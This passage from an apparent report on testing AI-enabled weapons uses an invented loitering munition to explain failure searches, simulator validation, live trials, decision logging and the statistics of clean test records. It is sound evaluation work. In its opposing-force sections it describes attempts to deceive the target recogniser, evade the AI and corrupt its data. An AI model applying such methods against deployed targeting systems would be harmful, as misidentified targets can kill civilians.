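In 2018, Tate and Sparrow argued that programmes would need tools that search for problems and use each result to choose what to test next. Several such tools were in development, but none had become standard. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook recommends automated searches for outliers, which are results far from the usual pattern, and for boundaries, where a small change in conditions produces a large change in behaviour.

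A search of this kind could work as follows for the invented munition:

1. Testers choose the factors to vary and a score for each run. Here the score is the munition's preference for the best permitted target minus its preference for the best other object. Below zero, it attacks the wrong thing.
2. They run a few hundred scenarios spread across all the factors.
3. They fit a surrogate model, which is a quick statistical approximation that predicts the score of untried scenarios and the uncertainty of each prediction.
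4. The search program picks new scenarios where the predicted score is close to zero or very uncertain.
5. The simulator runs them, and the program updates the surrogate model. These two steps repeat until the testers run out of time or stop learning anything new.
6. Testers take each failure and change one condition at a time to find out which ones matter.

The score makes this more efficient than recording only a pass or a failure. Suppose the first 200 runs produce no wrong attacks, but the scores on ploughed land under a low sun are barely above zero. The program uses the next 50 runs to test those conditions, and the munition attacks a tractor in four of them. If one in 1,000 scenarios led to such a failure, 250 random runs would have only a 22% chance of finding any.

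Testers can locate the boundary by repeatedly halving the gap between a success and a failure. If the munition chooses the tank with the sun at 40 degrees and the tractor with the sun at 8 degrees, they try 24 degrees next. Five runs narrow the gap from 32 degrees to 1. But this finds only one boundary. If the munition also chose the tractor between 33 and 35 degrees, the testers could easily miss it.

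The guidebook lists three tools for such searches, including the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, but its description of the method includes no results from them. Panev and colleagues published a simpler example, a search that used artificial aerial images and covered only kinds of scene that people had chosen beforehand.

An automated search has similar limits. It can vary only the factors that testers give it, and it works much better if scores fall gradually as scenarios get closer to a failure. If the scenarios around a failure all score high, the search may do no better than random sampling. The four wrong attacks in 50 runs do not mean that the wrong-target rate is 8%, because the program selected those scenarios for being dangerous. Testers also have to check that faults in the simulator did not cause the failures.

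### Searching the code's inputs directly

The Department of Defense also recommends what it calls context-independent testing, in which an automated tool examines the source code for inputs that would cause an unacceptable decision, without simulating a battlefield around the weapon. One such tool is Robustness Inside-Out Testing.

In the invented munition, for example, one part of the software receives a list of labelled objects and their positions, and returns the object to attack. A test tool could send it a missing position, a confidence of 120%, or two objects with the same identity number. Suppose the software replaces a missing position with zero, and zero falls inside the permitted area. The munition could then attack a vehicle outside that area. A scenario designer would probably not think of this, because it involves nothing unusual on the ground.

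The guidebook groups this method with fast simulation and formal mathematical analysis because all three can cover a large part of the possible situations. However, the tool may find inputs that the rest of the weapon could never produce, and the search does not measure how often the possible ones occur.

Formal verification also works much better on written rules than on learned recognition. Tate and Sparrow explain that engineers usually investigate an unwanted outcome by working backwards to the conditions that could cause it, but that with a deep learning network they generally cannot characterise all the inputs that lead to a given output. A verification tool could therefore prove that the munition never attacks an object labelled "bus", but not that it will label every bus correctly.

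### Alternating between cheap and accurate tests

Each way of running a test trades completeness against accuracy. Simple simulations can cover huge numbers of cases because they leave things out, while realistic trials are slow and expensive. The Department of Defense therefore recommends a repeated cycle:

1. Run large batches of cheap tests on one important component, such as the target detector and its camera.
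2. Remove the cases where the component is already known to fail or to succeed easily, since more of them would teach the testers little.
3. Run a few of the remaining cases in more accurate and expensive tests.
4. If the results agree, add more components or a wider range of conditions and start again.
5. If they disagree, find and repair the fault in the cheap simulation, then rerun its earlier tests.

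One of the accurate tests is processor-in-the-loop testing, in which the software runs on the weapon's own computer in real time. This can reveal delays that would not show up on a powerful desktop machine. If the hypothetical munition flies at 30 metres per second and takes 1.5 seconds to choose a target, it travels 45 metres in that time. Later stages add operators, live aircraft with simulated threats, and finally full trials.

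Suppose testers run 100,000 simulations of the invented munition that each need little computing power. In 90,000 it chooses a tank by a wide margin, and in 6,000 it correctly does not attack because too much of every tank is hidden. That leaves 4,000 close cases. The testers run 40 of these on the munition's own computer with detailed images, and then fly 12 of them on a range. The original simulations had predicted successful attacks on 11 of the 12 flights, but only seven succeed.

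The recordings show that moving tanks raise dust, which changes their labels and causes the munition to break off its attack. The simulator had no dust, so engineers add it and rerun the 100,000 cases. Now 9,000 are close, and some of the newly close cases were among the 90,000 that had looked easy.

This shows a risk in the second step, because the testers use a simulator that may be wrong to decide which cases to remove. To guard against this, they can run a random sample of the removed cases in accurate tests. If the simulator were wrong about 5% of them, a sample of 50 would have a 92% chance of including at least one of its errors. The guidebook notes that when the results disagree, the simulator is usually wrong, but testers should also check the range trial, because a badly placed target or a faulty camera could produce the same disagreement.

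The cycle starts with components because the complete weapon can interact with its surroundings in too many ways to test at once. But components that work separately may still fail together, so later rounds have to test the complete weapon.

### Validating the simulator

Some scenarios can be run only in simulation. DOT&E, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, reported in early 2025 that a facility called the Joint Simulation Environment had made adequate testing of the F-35 fighter possible by presenting the aircraft with dense threats that testers could not reproduce in open air. The office also stressed that simulations need to be checked against data from live tests.

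The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (DoD Manual 5000.102, 2024) sets the rules for simulations that replace required live data. Verification and validation supply evidence about the simulator, and accreditation is the formal decision that it is acceptable for a stated use. For operational testing, the service's operational test agency makes that decision. A simulator accredited for predicting a munition's flight would need separate accreditation for predicting which vehicle it attacks.

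The agency first sets criteria for accepting the simulator, including how much uncertainty it will tolerate. The validation plan lists the results that testers will compare, the conditions they will vary, and any important conditions they will leave out. Testers then collect live data and run the simulator under matching conditions, across as much of the intended range of use as possible. They record the simulator's predictions before each round of live tests, then use the test results to improve the simulator.

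The manual forbids validating a simulator with the data used to create, fit or train it. After engineers have used the 12 flights to add dust to the simulator, it will match those flights better. The team needs new flights to find out whether the repair works elsewhere.

Testers must also calculate how much live data they need to validate the simulator. Suppose the simulator predicts that a munition will succeed on 90% of flights in some condition, but the true rate is 75%. The testers plan to reject the simulator if too many live flights fail.

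| Live flights | Reject the simulator if at least this many fail | Chance of rejecting it if 90% is correct | Chance of rejecting it if the true rate is 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 4% | 59% |
| 40 | 8 | 4% | 82% |

With 20 flights, the testers would accept the faulty simulator about two times in five. They would also need enough flights in each important condition, because an overall average can hide errors that cancel out. A simulator that predicts 90% success on stubble and 70% on ploughed land has the right average even if the true figures are reversed.

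The manual distinguishes statistical uncertainty from systematic error because collecting more samples reduces only the first. If a million simulated attacks give a wrong-target rate of 1%, the statistical margin is only about 0.02 percentage points either way. But if the simulator shows only clean, new tractors, the real rate on muddy farms might be 3%, and another million runs in the same simulator would not reveal it.

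Where no live data exist, testers may compare the simulator with a more detailed one, ask experts to review it, or validate its parts separately. They may also extend live results using physical laws or other well-established knowledge, if they understand the simulator's limitations and state the uncertainty. Extending results this way is reasonable for the munition's dive but not for its choice of target. According to the manual, a lack of live data may prevent accreditation for some conditions.

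The guidebook favours simulators that the government owns, that are independent of the developer, and that run the weapon's actual software where practical. As with training data, programmes may have to negotiate access in the contract.

### Simulated images and simulated people

The Department of Defense uses the term "reality gap" for the differences that remain between a simulation and the world. For the invented munition, the largest differences are likely to be in the camera images and in how people behave.

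As with synthetic test images, engineers cannot tell in advance whether flaws such as overly smooth mud will matter to the recogniser. More detail helps, but it slows the simulation, so it can cover fewer scenarios.

Testers can avoid using images by having the simulator generate the recogniser's errors at random from measured rates. This is fast and useful for testing search patterns and rules. However, a simple version treats the errors in successive images as unrelated, so it would overestimate how many mistakes the munition's rule against changing labels prevents.

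Testers have little good evidence for how simulated people should behave. These characters follow scripts or learned patterns, and somebody has to decide what drivers do when they hear an explosion. Some might stop, turn round, shelter beside a tank or drive across a field. Testers can film volunteers on a range, but the volunteers know they won't be killed, so they may not react as they would in a real attack. The evidence is even poorer for enemy crews, who will adapt to the weapon.

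Real people can play some of these parts at simulator controls. This produces more varied behaviour, but it limits the simulation to real time, which rules out millions of runs. It helps only if the players know how the enemy operates.

Sensitivity analysis, which the manual allows where live data are missing, is often more practical. Testers vary the uncertain behaviour and see how much the result changes. For example, if the wrong-target rate stays near 1% whether none or half of the civilian drivers shelter beside tanks, testers have less need to know the true share. But if the rate rises from 0.4% to 3% over the same range, it crosses the specification's 2% limit, and further simulations cannot establish whether the munition would stay within that limit in a war.

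## Live trials with crews and an opposing force

In a live trial, a real munition flies over real vehicles. In the later trials, ordinary soldiers operate it against people playing the enemy. Testers can afford only a few of these flights, but the flights can reveal faults that nobody thought to put into a simulator.

### What shows up only in flight

The Department of Defense warns that testers will overestimate an autonomous system's performance if they give its components only ideal inputs, without the noise and delays of real hardware. Suppose the invented munition's motor shakes the camera by half a milliradian during each exposure. At 1,000 metres this smears the image by half a metre, which is wider than a tank's gun barrel. The recogniser may then miss the gun and fail to identify tanks that it would have found in sharp stored images.

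Delays can also make the munition misjudge the position of a target it has identified correctly. It calculates a vehicle's position partly from the direction its camera is pointing. Suppose the munition is turning at 15 degrees per second, and its software matches each picture with a direction measured 0.2 seconds too late. The direction is then wrong by 3 degrees, which at 800 metres puts the calculated position 42 metres from the true one. The munition could correctly label a tank but start its dive at a nearby tractor. This could happen even if the camera, the recogniser and the navigation system had each passed their own tests.

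Testers also need to see what happens when signals fail. The invented munition has no radio link in flight, but its crew must confirm the positions of friendly tanks no more than 10 minutes before launch. On a busy radio network this might take 15 minutes, and the crew would have to choose between waiting and launching on old information. For a weapon whose operator can halt it, testers should cut the link at several moments, including during the dive, because the operator cannot intervene once the link fails.

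Two US Navy trials in 2025 went wrong in ways that tests of separate components could easily miss. Reuters reported that August that a drone boat had stalled off California, and that a second one hit it and vaulted over its deck while officials tried to fix the software. In a trial some weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Reuters attributed the incidents to software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software. Neither incident involved choosing a target, but a weapon that selects targets has the same kinds of connections between components and people.

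The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing therefore requires testers to evaluate the AI together with the rest of the weapon and its users. They measure how often the system does its task correctly, how often it does something unintended, and how quickly it responds. They also check whether users notice unexpected behaviour in time to react. The invented munition's crew cannot react after launch, so their mistakes before launch matter more. If a tired soldier swaps two digits in a map reference, the munition may work as designed but search the wrong 20 square kilometres. An engineer who helped write the software would probably make that mistake less often, so trials run only by engineers would understate the risk.

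### From the bench to a free exercise

Testers normally add real components in stages to find dangerous faults while the weapon can still do little harm. The table shows a possible sequence for the invented munition.

| Stage | What is real | What is simulated or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Bench | The munition's computer and software | Flight, images and targets |
| Captive flight | Camera, weather and vehicles | The dive and the warhead |
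| Live flight with simulated targets | Airframe, controls and crew | Some or all of the targets |
| Closed range | The whole munition except its explosive, and the target vehicles | Civilians, and an enemy with a free choice |
| Free-play exercise | Crews, radio traffic and an opponent who makes decisions | Most civilians, and the danger of death |

The bench stage is the processor-in-the-loop testing that follows the cheap simulations. Testers can also connect the munition's computer to simulators used by real operators, to see whether the operators trust the weapon more or less than its performance justifies.

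For a captive flight, engineers attach the munition, with an inert warhead, to the underside of another aircraft. Its camera and software choose targets as normal, but the munition stays attached. If it passes some tanks every four minutes on a two-hour flight, it makes 30 passes, and ten such flights produce 300 without using up any munitions. But 300 passes over the same tanks in the same field provide less information than passes in 300 different situations. The carrying aircraft also vibrates differently from the munition in free flight, and it has to pull out of any dive, so testers get no images from the last part of an attack.

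The software can also fly in a substitute aircraft before its own airframe is ready. According to the Department of Defense, a programme might start with a foam hobby aircraft, then use a small military drone and finally a modified fighter. Testers know how these aircraft behave, which makes faults in the new software easier to isolate. But the results may not carry over to the intended aircraft, especially if the substitute has a steadier camera.

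Next, the real munition flies while a computer feeds it simulated targets. Engineers call this live, virtual and constructive testing. "Live" refers to real equipment and people, "virtual" usually to simulators that people operate, and "constructive" to forces that exist only in a computer. Testers can put a simulated bus full of passengers beside a simulated tank without endangering anybody. This method suits radar-guided weapons better than camera-guided ones, because a simulated radar target can be little more than a list of positions and speeds. The invented munition uses a camera, so the computer has to draw each tank into the picture. The drawn tank has not been seen through real haze or a shaking lens, so finding it is weaker evidence than finding a real one.

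On a closed range, testers control where every real vehicle stands and moves. They can also deliberately cause failures, such as the loss of satellite navigation, to check that the munition ends its flight as specified. The munition's dive takes 12 seconds, and every attack must finish within 30 minutes. To test this limit, testers could reveal a tank for the first time after 29 minutes 40 seconds on one flight and after 29 minutes 50 seconds on another. The munition would be permitted to attack the first tank immediately, but it should not attack the second because the dive would end after the 30-minute limit.

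In a free-play exercise, the crew and the opposing force make their own decisions, which can produce situations that no tester would have scripted. After any important software change, testers have to repeat some of the earlier stages, because a fix that improves target recognition in dust might worsen it in haze.

Some flights in such a programme are experiments rather than tests. The Department of Defense separates experiments, which explore what a system can do, from tests of whether it meets its requirements. The criteria for success may change during an experiment. That is reasonable when engineers are looking for unknown problems, but a manufacturer should not later present the best flights as evidence that its weapon meets a 2% error limit.

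### Recording why the weapon chose

When a munition dives at the wrong vehicle, film of the impact seldom shows why. Testers need to record, at each decision, what the sensors received, how the software ranked the possible targets, how much confidence it assigned to each label, and which rule allowed or blocked the attack. The Department of Defense calls this cognitive instrumentation.

Suppose the invented munition attacks a tractor on the range although two tanks were in view. Its records show the following.

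| Vehicle | Label | Confidence | Rank | Rule applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank 1 | Tank | 94% | 1 | Withheld: 40% of the vehicle hidden |
| Tank 2 | Tank | 90% | 2 | Withheld: label changed between images |
| Tractor | Tank | 88% | 3 | Released |
| Excavator | Excavator | 97% | None | Withheld: not a permitted target |

The fault was the tractor's label. The ranking was right, and so were the rules that excluded both tanks. Without the last column, engineers might blame the ranking because the munition passed over two better candidates, but changing it would not have fixed the label.

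The stored images can help engineers find out why the software labelled a tractor as a tank. They feed the images back through the same version of the software. If it makes the same mistake, they can alter one detail at a time to see what changes the label. For example, the label might change to "tractor" when they erase a raised loading arm that resembles a gun. If the software labels the tractor correctly in the replay, they should look for a fault that occurred only in flight, such as a delay or an overheated processor.

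Testers need to keep the same records for flights that end without an attack. Suppose there are 40 such flights, and on three of them the munition selected a bus but ran out of time before it could dive. Counting only attacks would miss these three errors. If a runtime monitor (a separate on-board check) blocks a dive at a bus, testers should record both the wrong choice and the successful block.

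Live trials also need an independent record of where every vehicle and person was, timed by clocks that agree closely with the munition's. If one clock is two seconds off, a lorry moving at 15 metres per second will appear 30 metres from its true position.

All this produces a lot of data, since ten images per second at 5 megabytes each come to 90 gigabytes in half an hour. The recorder has to survive the dive or send its data out beforehand. Recording can also slow the software down and change the behaviour under study, so testers might make some flights with most recording switched off and compare the results. Even complete records can show that the recogniser was 88% confident that a tractor was a tank without showing why, and the Department of Defense expects that testers will sometimes need other tools to explain an AI component's output.

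### Why a range is a poor copy of a battlefield

Test ranges are empty, which makes them good places to drop bombs but makes the test too easy for a weapon that has to distinguish tanks from everything else.

Suppose the range for the invented munition has 5 tanks and 8 other vehicles instead of the specified 20. With the same 95% recall and 1% false-positive rate as before, about 1.7% of the recogniser's "tank" labels will be wrong on the range, compared with 4% on the full mix. If the munition chose at random among the vehicles labelled "tank", it would meet the 2% limit on the range but fail it on the specified mix.

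The vehicles and the ground also become familiar. A range may use the same few tanks for years, with the same dents and faded paint. If the manufacturer collected training images there, the recogniser may have learned the tracks and bushes around the tanks, as networks learned the backgrounds in Shaya's radar experiments. Testers can guard against this by borrowing different vehicles and keeping at least one test site from the developers until the trial.

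Safety rules also make the trial easier than combat. Range officers clear people from the range and may cancel flights in poor visibility, so the munition meets better weather than it would in a war. The Federal Aviation Administration restricts where and when uncrewed aircraft, including military ones, can fly outside the ranges, as Trevithick and Altman (2026) note in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*. An army therefore cannot simply send its munition to search a working farm district.

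The equipment is often unsuitable too. The Department of Defense acknowledges that its test facilities were designed for older systems and that current ranges lack software for evaluating autonomous behaviour. It adds that individual programmes have built most of the existing tools for their own use.

Finally, every complete attack may destroy a munition and damage a target. At a hypothetical $80,000 per munition, 60 attacks would use $4.8 million of munitions, not counting the cost of the range. Testers therefore tend to save complete attacks for a few important conditions, so they have little chance of encountering a rare one.

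### Stand-ins for civilians

Since testers cannot let a weapon dive near real civilians, they use substitutes. Empty buses and tractors are the simplest. Remote-controlled vehicles can move through the area during a live dive, and heated dummies can look roughly like people to a thermal camera. Volunteers can drive or walk through the area during captive flights, when the munition cannot attack.

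Each substitute omits something. A dummy doesn't run or pick up a child, and volunteers go where the testers tell them to. Testers also tend to use vehicles they can hire locally, which may look very different from those in the country where the army expects to fight.

The larger gap in combining these methods is that nobody observes how people react in the final 12 seconds of an attack, or whether their reactions change the munition's choice of target. Flights with real people present leave out the real dive, which is carried out only among dummies and empty vehicles.

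Although the operating envelope excludes inhabited buildings, a family may still drive across an empty field. Testers therefore need some flights in which civilian stand-ins enter the area after launch, when the commander can no longer do anything about them.

### Why the opponent has to adapt

A trial against parked tanks cannot show how a weapon performs once a real enemy has lost a few tanks and changed its behaviour. The Marines who outwitted DARPA's detector found its weaknesses in a day once they had a reason to look.

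An opposing force gives the trial people whose job is to make the weapon fail. The exercise director has to settle several things in advance:

- The force's goal, such as moving ten tanks across a valley within two hours.
- Its knowledge of the weapon, which could be nothing, what an enemy might learn by watching it, or the full technical documents.
- Its equipment and time to prepare.
- Its freedom, from a fixed script to any action that the safety rules allow.

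The test report should state how much the opposing force knew and how long it had to prepare. A success against an opponent with no information and an hour to prepare is much less impressive than one against a well-informed team that had a month.

Suppose the invented munition makes 20 flights against each of three opponents.

| Opponent | Attacks on permitted targets | Attacks on wrong targets | Flights without an attack |
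|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a script | 16 | 0 | 4 |
| Acts freely, has never seen the weapon | 14 | 0 | 6 |
| Acts freely, has studied the first 40 flights | 9 | 3 | 8 |

Across all 60 flights, three of 42 attacks were wrong, or 7%. All three were among the 12 attacks made against the best-informed opponent, a rate of 25%. The average is misleading because an enemy that found a successful method would keep using it.

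Testers should also count the two kinds of failure separately, because a munition that finds no target loses the army an opportunity, while one that the opponent causes to attack something else may kill somebody. A weapon that missed half of its opportunities but never attacked a wrong target could be preferable to one that found more tanks and occasionally hit a bus. Testers can also record how many flights the opponent needed to find a weakness, how much effort it took to exploit, and whether the crew noticed anything wrong.

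Live trials with an opposing force include attempts to deceive the weapon. The Department of Defense's manual requires live-fire testing of AI-enabled systems to include attempts to evade the AI and corrupt its data. Armed forces have good reason to keep the methods secret, but decision-makers still need to know how often the methods worked and with what consequences.

An opposing team with the weapon's full documents may find weaknesses that a real enemy would never discover, and a manufacturer could fairly object to failing on that basis alone. The results still help guide repairs, and real enemies do capture weapons and steal documents. Testing against both well-informed and poorly informed teams gives a range of results. After the repairs, a new team should try again, because the first team would mainly check whether its old methods still worked.

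The opposing force is an imperfect substitute for a real enemy. The Department of Defense cautions that assumptions about the adversary may be wrong. The players usually come from the same army as the crew and may have learned similar tactics. They also obey safety rules and cannot hide among real civilians, so testers learn little about how the weapon would perform against an enemy who does hide among them.

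### Trials of AI-flown fighters

The best-documented recent trials with a live opponent involved the X-62A, an F-16 fighter modified so that experimental software can fly it. In December 2022, DARPA first flew it with software trained by machine learning, against simulated adversaries and with simulated weapons. The programme's manager reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations. By September 2023 the software was flying practice dogfights against a human pilot in a real F-16, coming within about 600 metres. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout, and DARPA reported that they never had to take over during the dogfights.

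DARPA counted 21 test flights between those dates, with more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. Frequent changes are sensible in an experiment, but they mean the flights were not 21 trials of one fixed system. DARPA did not publish who won the dogfights. The flights showed that learned software could manoeuvre safely near another aircraft under supervision. They did not test whether it could pick an enemy out of mixed traffic, because everyone knew which aircraft was the opponent.

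The US Air Force's current programme has followed a similar build-up. Its collaborative combat aircraft, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, are jet drones designed to fly with crewed fighters. Earlier in 2026 the YFQ-42A flew with inert weapons. The Air Force said these flights checked the aircraft's handling, its data link with the weapon, and whether it carried out operators' commands precisely (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*).

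Live firing began in July with a YFQ-44A over the Mojave Desert (D'Urso, 2026, *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time*). In October, a pilot in an F-22 fighter controlled a YFQ-44A from the air (Singsit, 2026, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*). Drones running software from the company Shield AI then flew in formation and practised long-range air combat (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*).

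The YFQ-42A's first missile shot followed in November, against a digital target in secluded airspace, according to Stassis (2026) in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*. The shot could reveal problems with release from the weapons bay because the missile and aircraft were real, but very little about the risk of misidentifying targets, because the target was digital and the airspace had been cleared.

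On 3 December the Air Force confirmed that its drones had left Nevada for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise with crewed fighters. Flight trackers showed two of each type landing in Florida. Trevithick and Altman quote Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, whose unit is preparing the drones for service. He hopes the exercise will build pilots' trust and answer practical questions such as "Does the button I push to say 'target' work properly?" His question suggests that a person will designate the targets. If so, the exercise would provide evidence about radios, controls and teamwork, but hardly any about a weapon that selects its own targets. The Air Force had already ordered both types into production and planned for at least 500 aircraft by 2032.

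## What a clean test record can and cannot prove

Suppose the invented munition makes 60 attacks on the range and chooses a permitted target every time, so its measured wrong-target rate is zero. A munition that chose wrongly in 2% of attacks, the most the specification allows, would have a 30% chance of making 60 attacks without an error. Testers can use a clean record to put an upper limit on the error rate, but with 60 attacks that limit is fairly high.

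### The bound for zero failures

If a munition chooses wrongly with probability p on each attack, and the result of one attack has no bearing on the next, the chance of n correct attacks in a row is (1 − p)^n. Testers usually look for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If a weapon attacks the wrong target with probability p, the chance that n independent attacks are all clean is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95% upper limit on p. The limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. After 60 clean attacks, testers can say with 95% confidence that the wrong-target rate is below about 5%, and after 300 that it is below about 1%.

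The table applies the exact formula to the limits in the invented specification, using the earlier hypothetical price of $80,000 per munition. The last row would matter to an army that expects to make 10,000 attacks in a war and wants no more than one, on average, to go wrong.

| Limit on wrong attacks | Clean attacks needed | Cost of munitions |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (all wrong targets) | 149 | $12 million |
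| 0.5% (civilian or friendly vehicles) | 598 | $48 million |
| 0.1% (ambulances and buses) | 2,995 | $240 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | $2.4 billion |

Captive flights would cost much less, but they leave out the end of the attack.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that "95% confidence" means a weapon worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of producing a clean record. It does not mean that the weapon has a 95% chance of meeting the limit. If an army tested 100 designs that all erred slightly more than 2% of the time, about five would pass, even though none of them meets the specification.

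A zero-failure test also often fails good weapons. A munition with a true wrong-target rate of 1%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of making 149 clean attacks. Testers can allow for this by planning a longer trial that tolerates a few errors. One error in 236 attacks supports the same claim as none in 149, and so do two errors in 313. But testers have to choose the rule before the trial starts. If the manufacturer may abandon each failed series and begin again, a munition with a 2% error rate has about a 22% chance of completing a clean series of 149 within five attempts. A report that mentioned only the clean series would be misleading.

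The formula also assumes that the attacks are independent. Suppose testers make ten attacks at each of 15 sites, and the vehicles and light at each site stay the same, so that all ten attacks succeed or fail together. The testers have 150 clean attacks but only 15 independent results, so they can conclude only that the error rate is below about 18%, not 2%. Real trials would probably fall between this extreme and full independence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives bounds for cases where assessors are unsure whether results are independent. Its method requires more additional testing after consecutive failures than after the same number of scattered failures.

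### Very low failure rates

Engineers faced this problem decades ago with aircraft software. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) notes that this is not unreasonable, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

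Nobody can confirm a very low failure rate by running the system and waiting for it to fail. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

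Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics. Suppose an assessor starts with no knowledge of the failure rate and the software runs for a time t₀ without failing. The chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is t₀ / (t₀ + t). If t equals t₀, the chance is 50%. For the invented munition, 149 clean attacks would give about an even chance that the next 149 will also be clean, but only a 13% chance that the next 1,000 will be.

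Finding and repairing faults helps less as testing goes on. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failures from tests of a command-and-control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, so engineers repair them first and are left with rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

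Testers can partly overcome this problem for systems that make few decisions. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system handled only one input a month, and testers could run each input in a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years would shrink to 16 days. They thought this would rarely help with aircraft controls, which handle ten or more inputs a second. A loitering munition is closer to the one-input-a-month system, because it chooses a target only a few times per flight. At one second per attack, a single processor could simulate 30,000 attacks in under nine hours.

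Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their earlier paper and agreed that cheap computing had made much longer tests possible. With speed no longer the main difficulty, confidence in the results depended more on whether the simulated environment was right and whether testers could reliably tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

Driverless cars are the best-known modern case. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the zero-failure formula to the American road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, estimating their death rate to within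 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet.

Companies have since covered distances that seemed out of reach in 2016. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million driverless miles by the end of March and was adding over 4 million a week. Its cars had 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers in the same areas. This is strong evidence about serious injuries, which take fewer miles to measure than deaths because they are more common.

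Waymo gathered most of this evidence while carrying passengers on the roads where it meant to operate. An army can't do the equivalent in peacetime, because the conditions it cares about include an enemy trying to survive. In a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Lorenzo Strigini agreed with the RAND conclusion but pointed out that the calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. That assumption is much less likely to hold for a weapon than for a taxi.

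### When the mix of conditions changes

Suppose the army wants to extend the invented munition's operating envelope from open farmland to built-up areas. Unknown to the testers, the munition chooses the wrong target in 0.5% of attacks on open ground and 8% of attacks in built-up areas, partly because there are more civilian vehicles in built-up areas. Its overall error rate therefore depends on where the attacks take place.

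| Share of attacks on open ground | Share in built-up areas | Overall wrong-target rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 8% = 1.25% |
| 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 8% = 2% |
| 30% | 70% | 0.3 × 0.5% + 0.7 × 8% = 5.75% |

The munition is well within the 2% limit with the first mix but has nearly three times the permitted rate with the last, although its software is the same.

Suppose a weapon makes errors in 0.5% of attacks on open ground and 8% of attacks in built-up areas. The testers expect 90% of attacks to take place on open ground, so they plan 149 test attacks, with 134 on open ground and 15 in built-up areas. The chance of no errors is 0.995^134, or 51%, on open ground and 0.92^15, or 29%, in built-up areas, so the chance of an entirely clean record is about 15%. With that record, the testers would correctly report 95% confidence that the error rate was below 2%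 for that mix. If 70% of attacks in the war took place in built-up areas, the actual error rate would be 5.75%.

If the testers had used the 30/70 mix from the start, they would almost certainly have found the problem, because the chance of 149 clean attacks would have been about 1 in 7,300.

Testers can reduce this risk by calculating a separate upper limit on the error rate for each setting. Fifteen clean attacks in built-up areas show only that the error rate there is below about 18%. Even the 134 attacks on open ground are slightly too few to prove a rate below 2%. To prove that separately for both settings, the testers need 149 clean attacks in each, 298 in total. For ten settings they need 1,490, at a cost of about $119 million in munitions. "Built-up area" is also a broad category that covers both a quiet suburb and a crowded market.

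The commander doesn't fully control the mix either, because it depends on where in the search area the attacks happen. If 90% of the area is farmland but most of the tanks are parked in its one village, most of the attacks will happen in the village.

Driverless cars show that a good average can include much weaker results in some places. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the American road-safety institute IIHS, found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers across four cities between 2021 and 2024. The figure was 76% fewer in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, the cars had 4% more crashes per mile than human drivers, though they had driven relatively little there. A city that relied on the average could greatly overestimate how much the cars would reduce crashes.

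### Limits that more trials do not remove

If testers know which settings matter, they can at least add trials in each. Some risks remain however many trials they run.

If nobody thinks of a condition and it never occurs in the trials, n is zero for that condition, and the formula gives no upper limit on the error rate. The condition can be a familiar one. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes eight F-22 fighters that lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Everybody knew that the line existed, but testing had not revealed how the software would react to it.

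An enemy who learns from experience can make conditions that were rare in trials common in use. Suppose some arrangement of vehicles makes the munition choose the wrong target 60% of the time, but occurs by chance in only one attack in 1,000. A trial of 149 attacks would have a 14% chance of including it at least once. At that frequency, it would add only 0.06 percentage points to the wrong-target rate. If the enemy discovered the arrangement and created it in half of all attacks, the rate would rise to at least 30%.

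Testers can hire an opposing force to look for such weaknesses, and a failed search by a capable team is useful evidence. But testers cannot use it to estimate p, since nobody can say how likely a future enemy is to succeed where the team failed.

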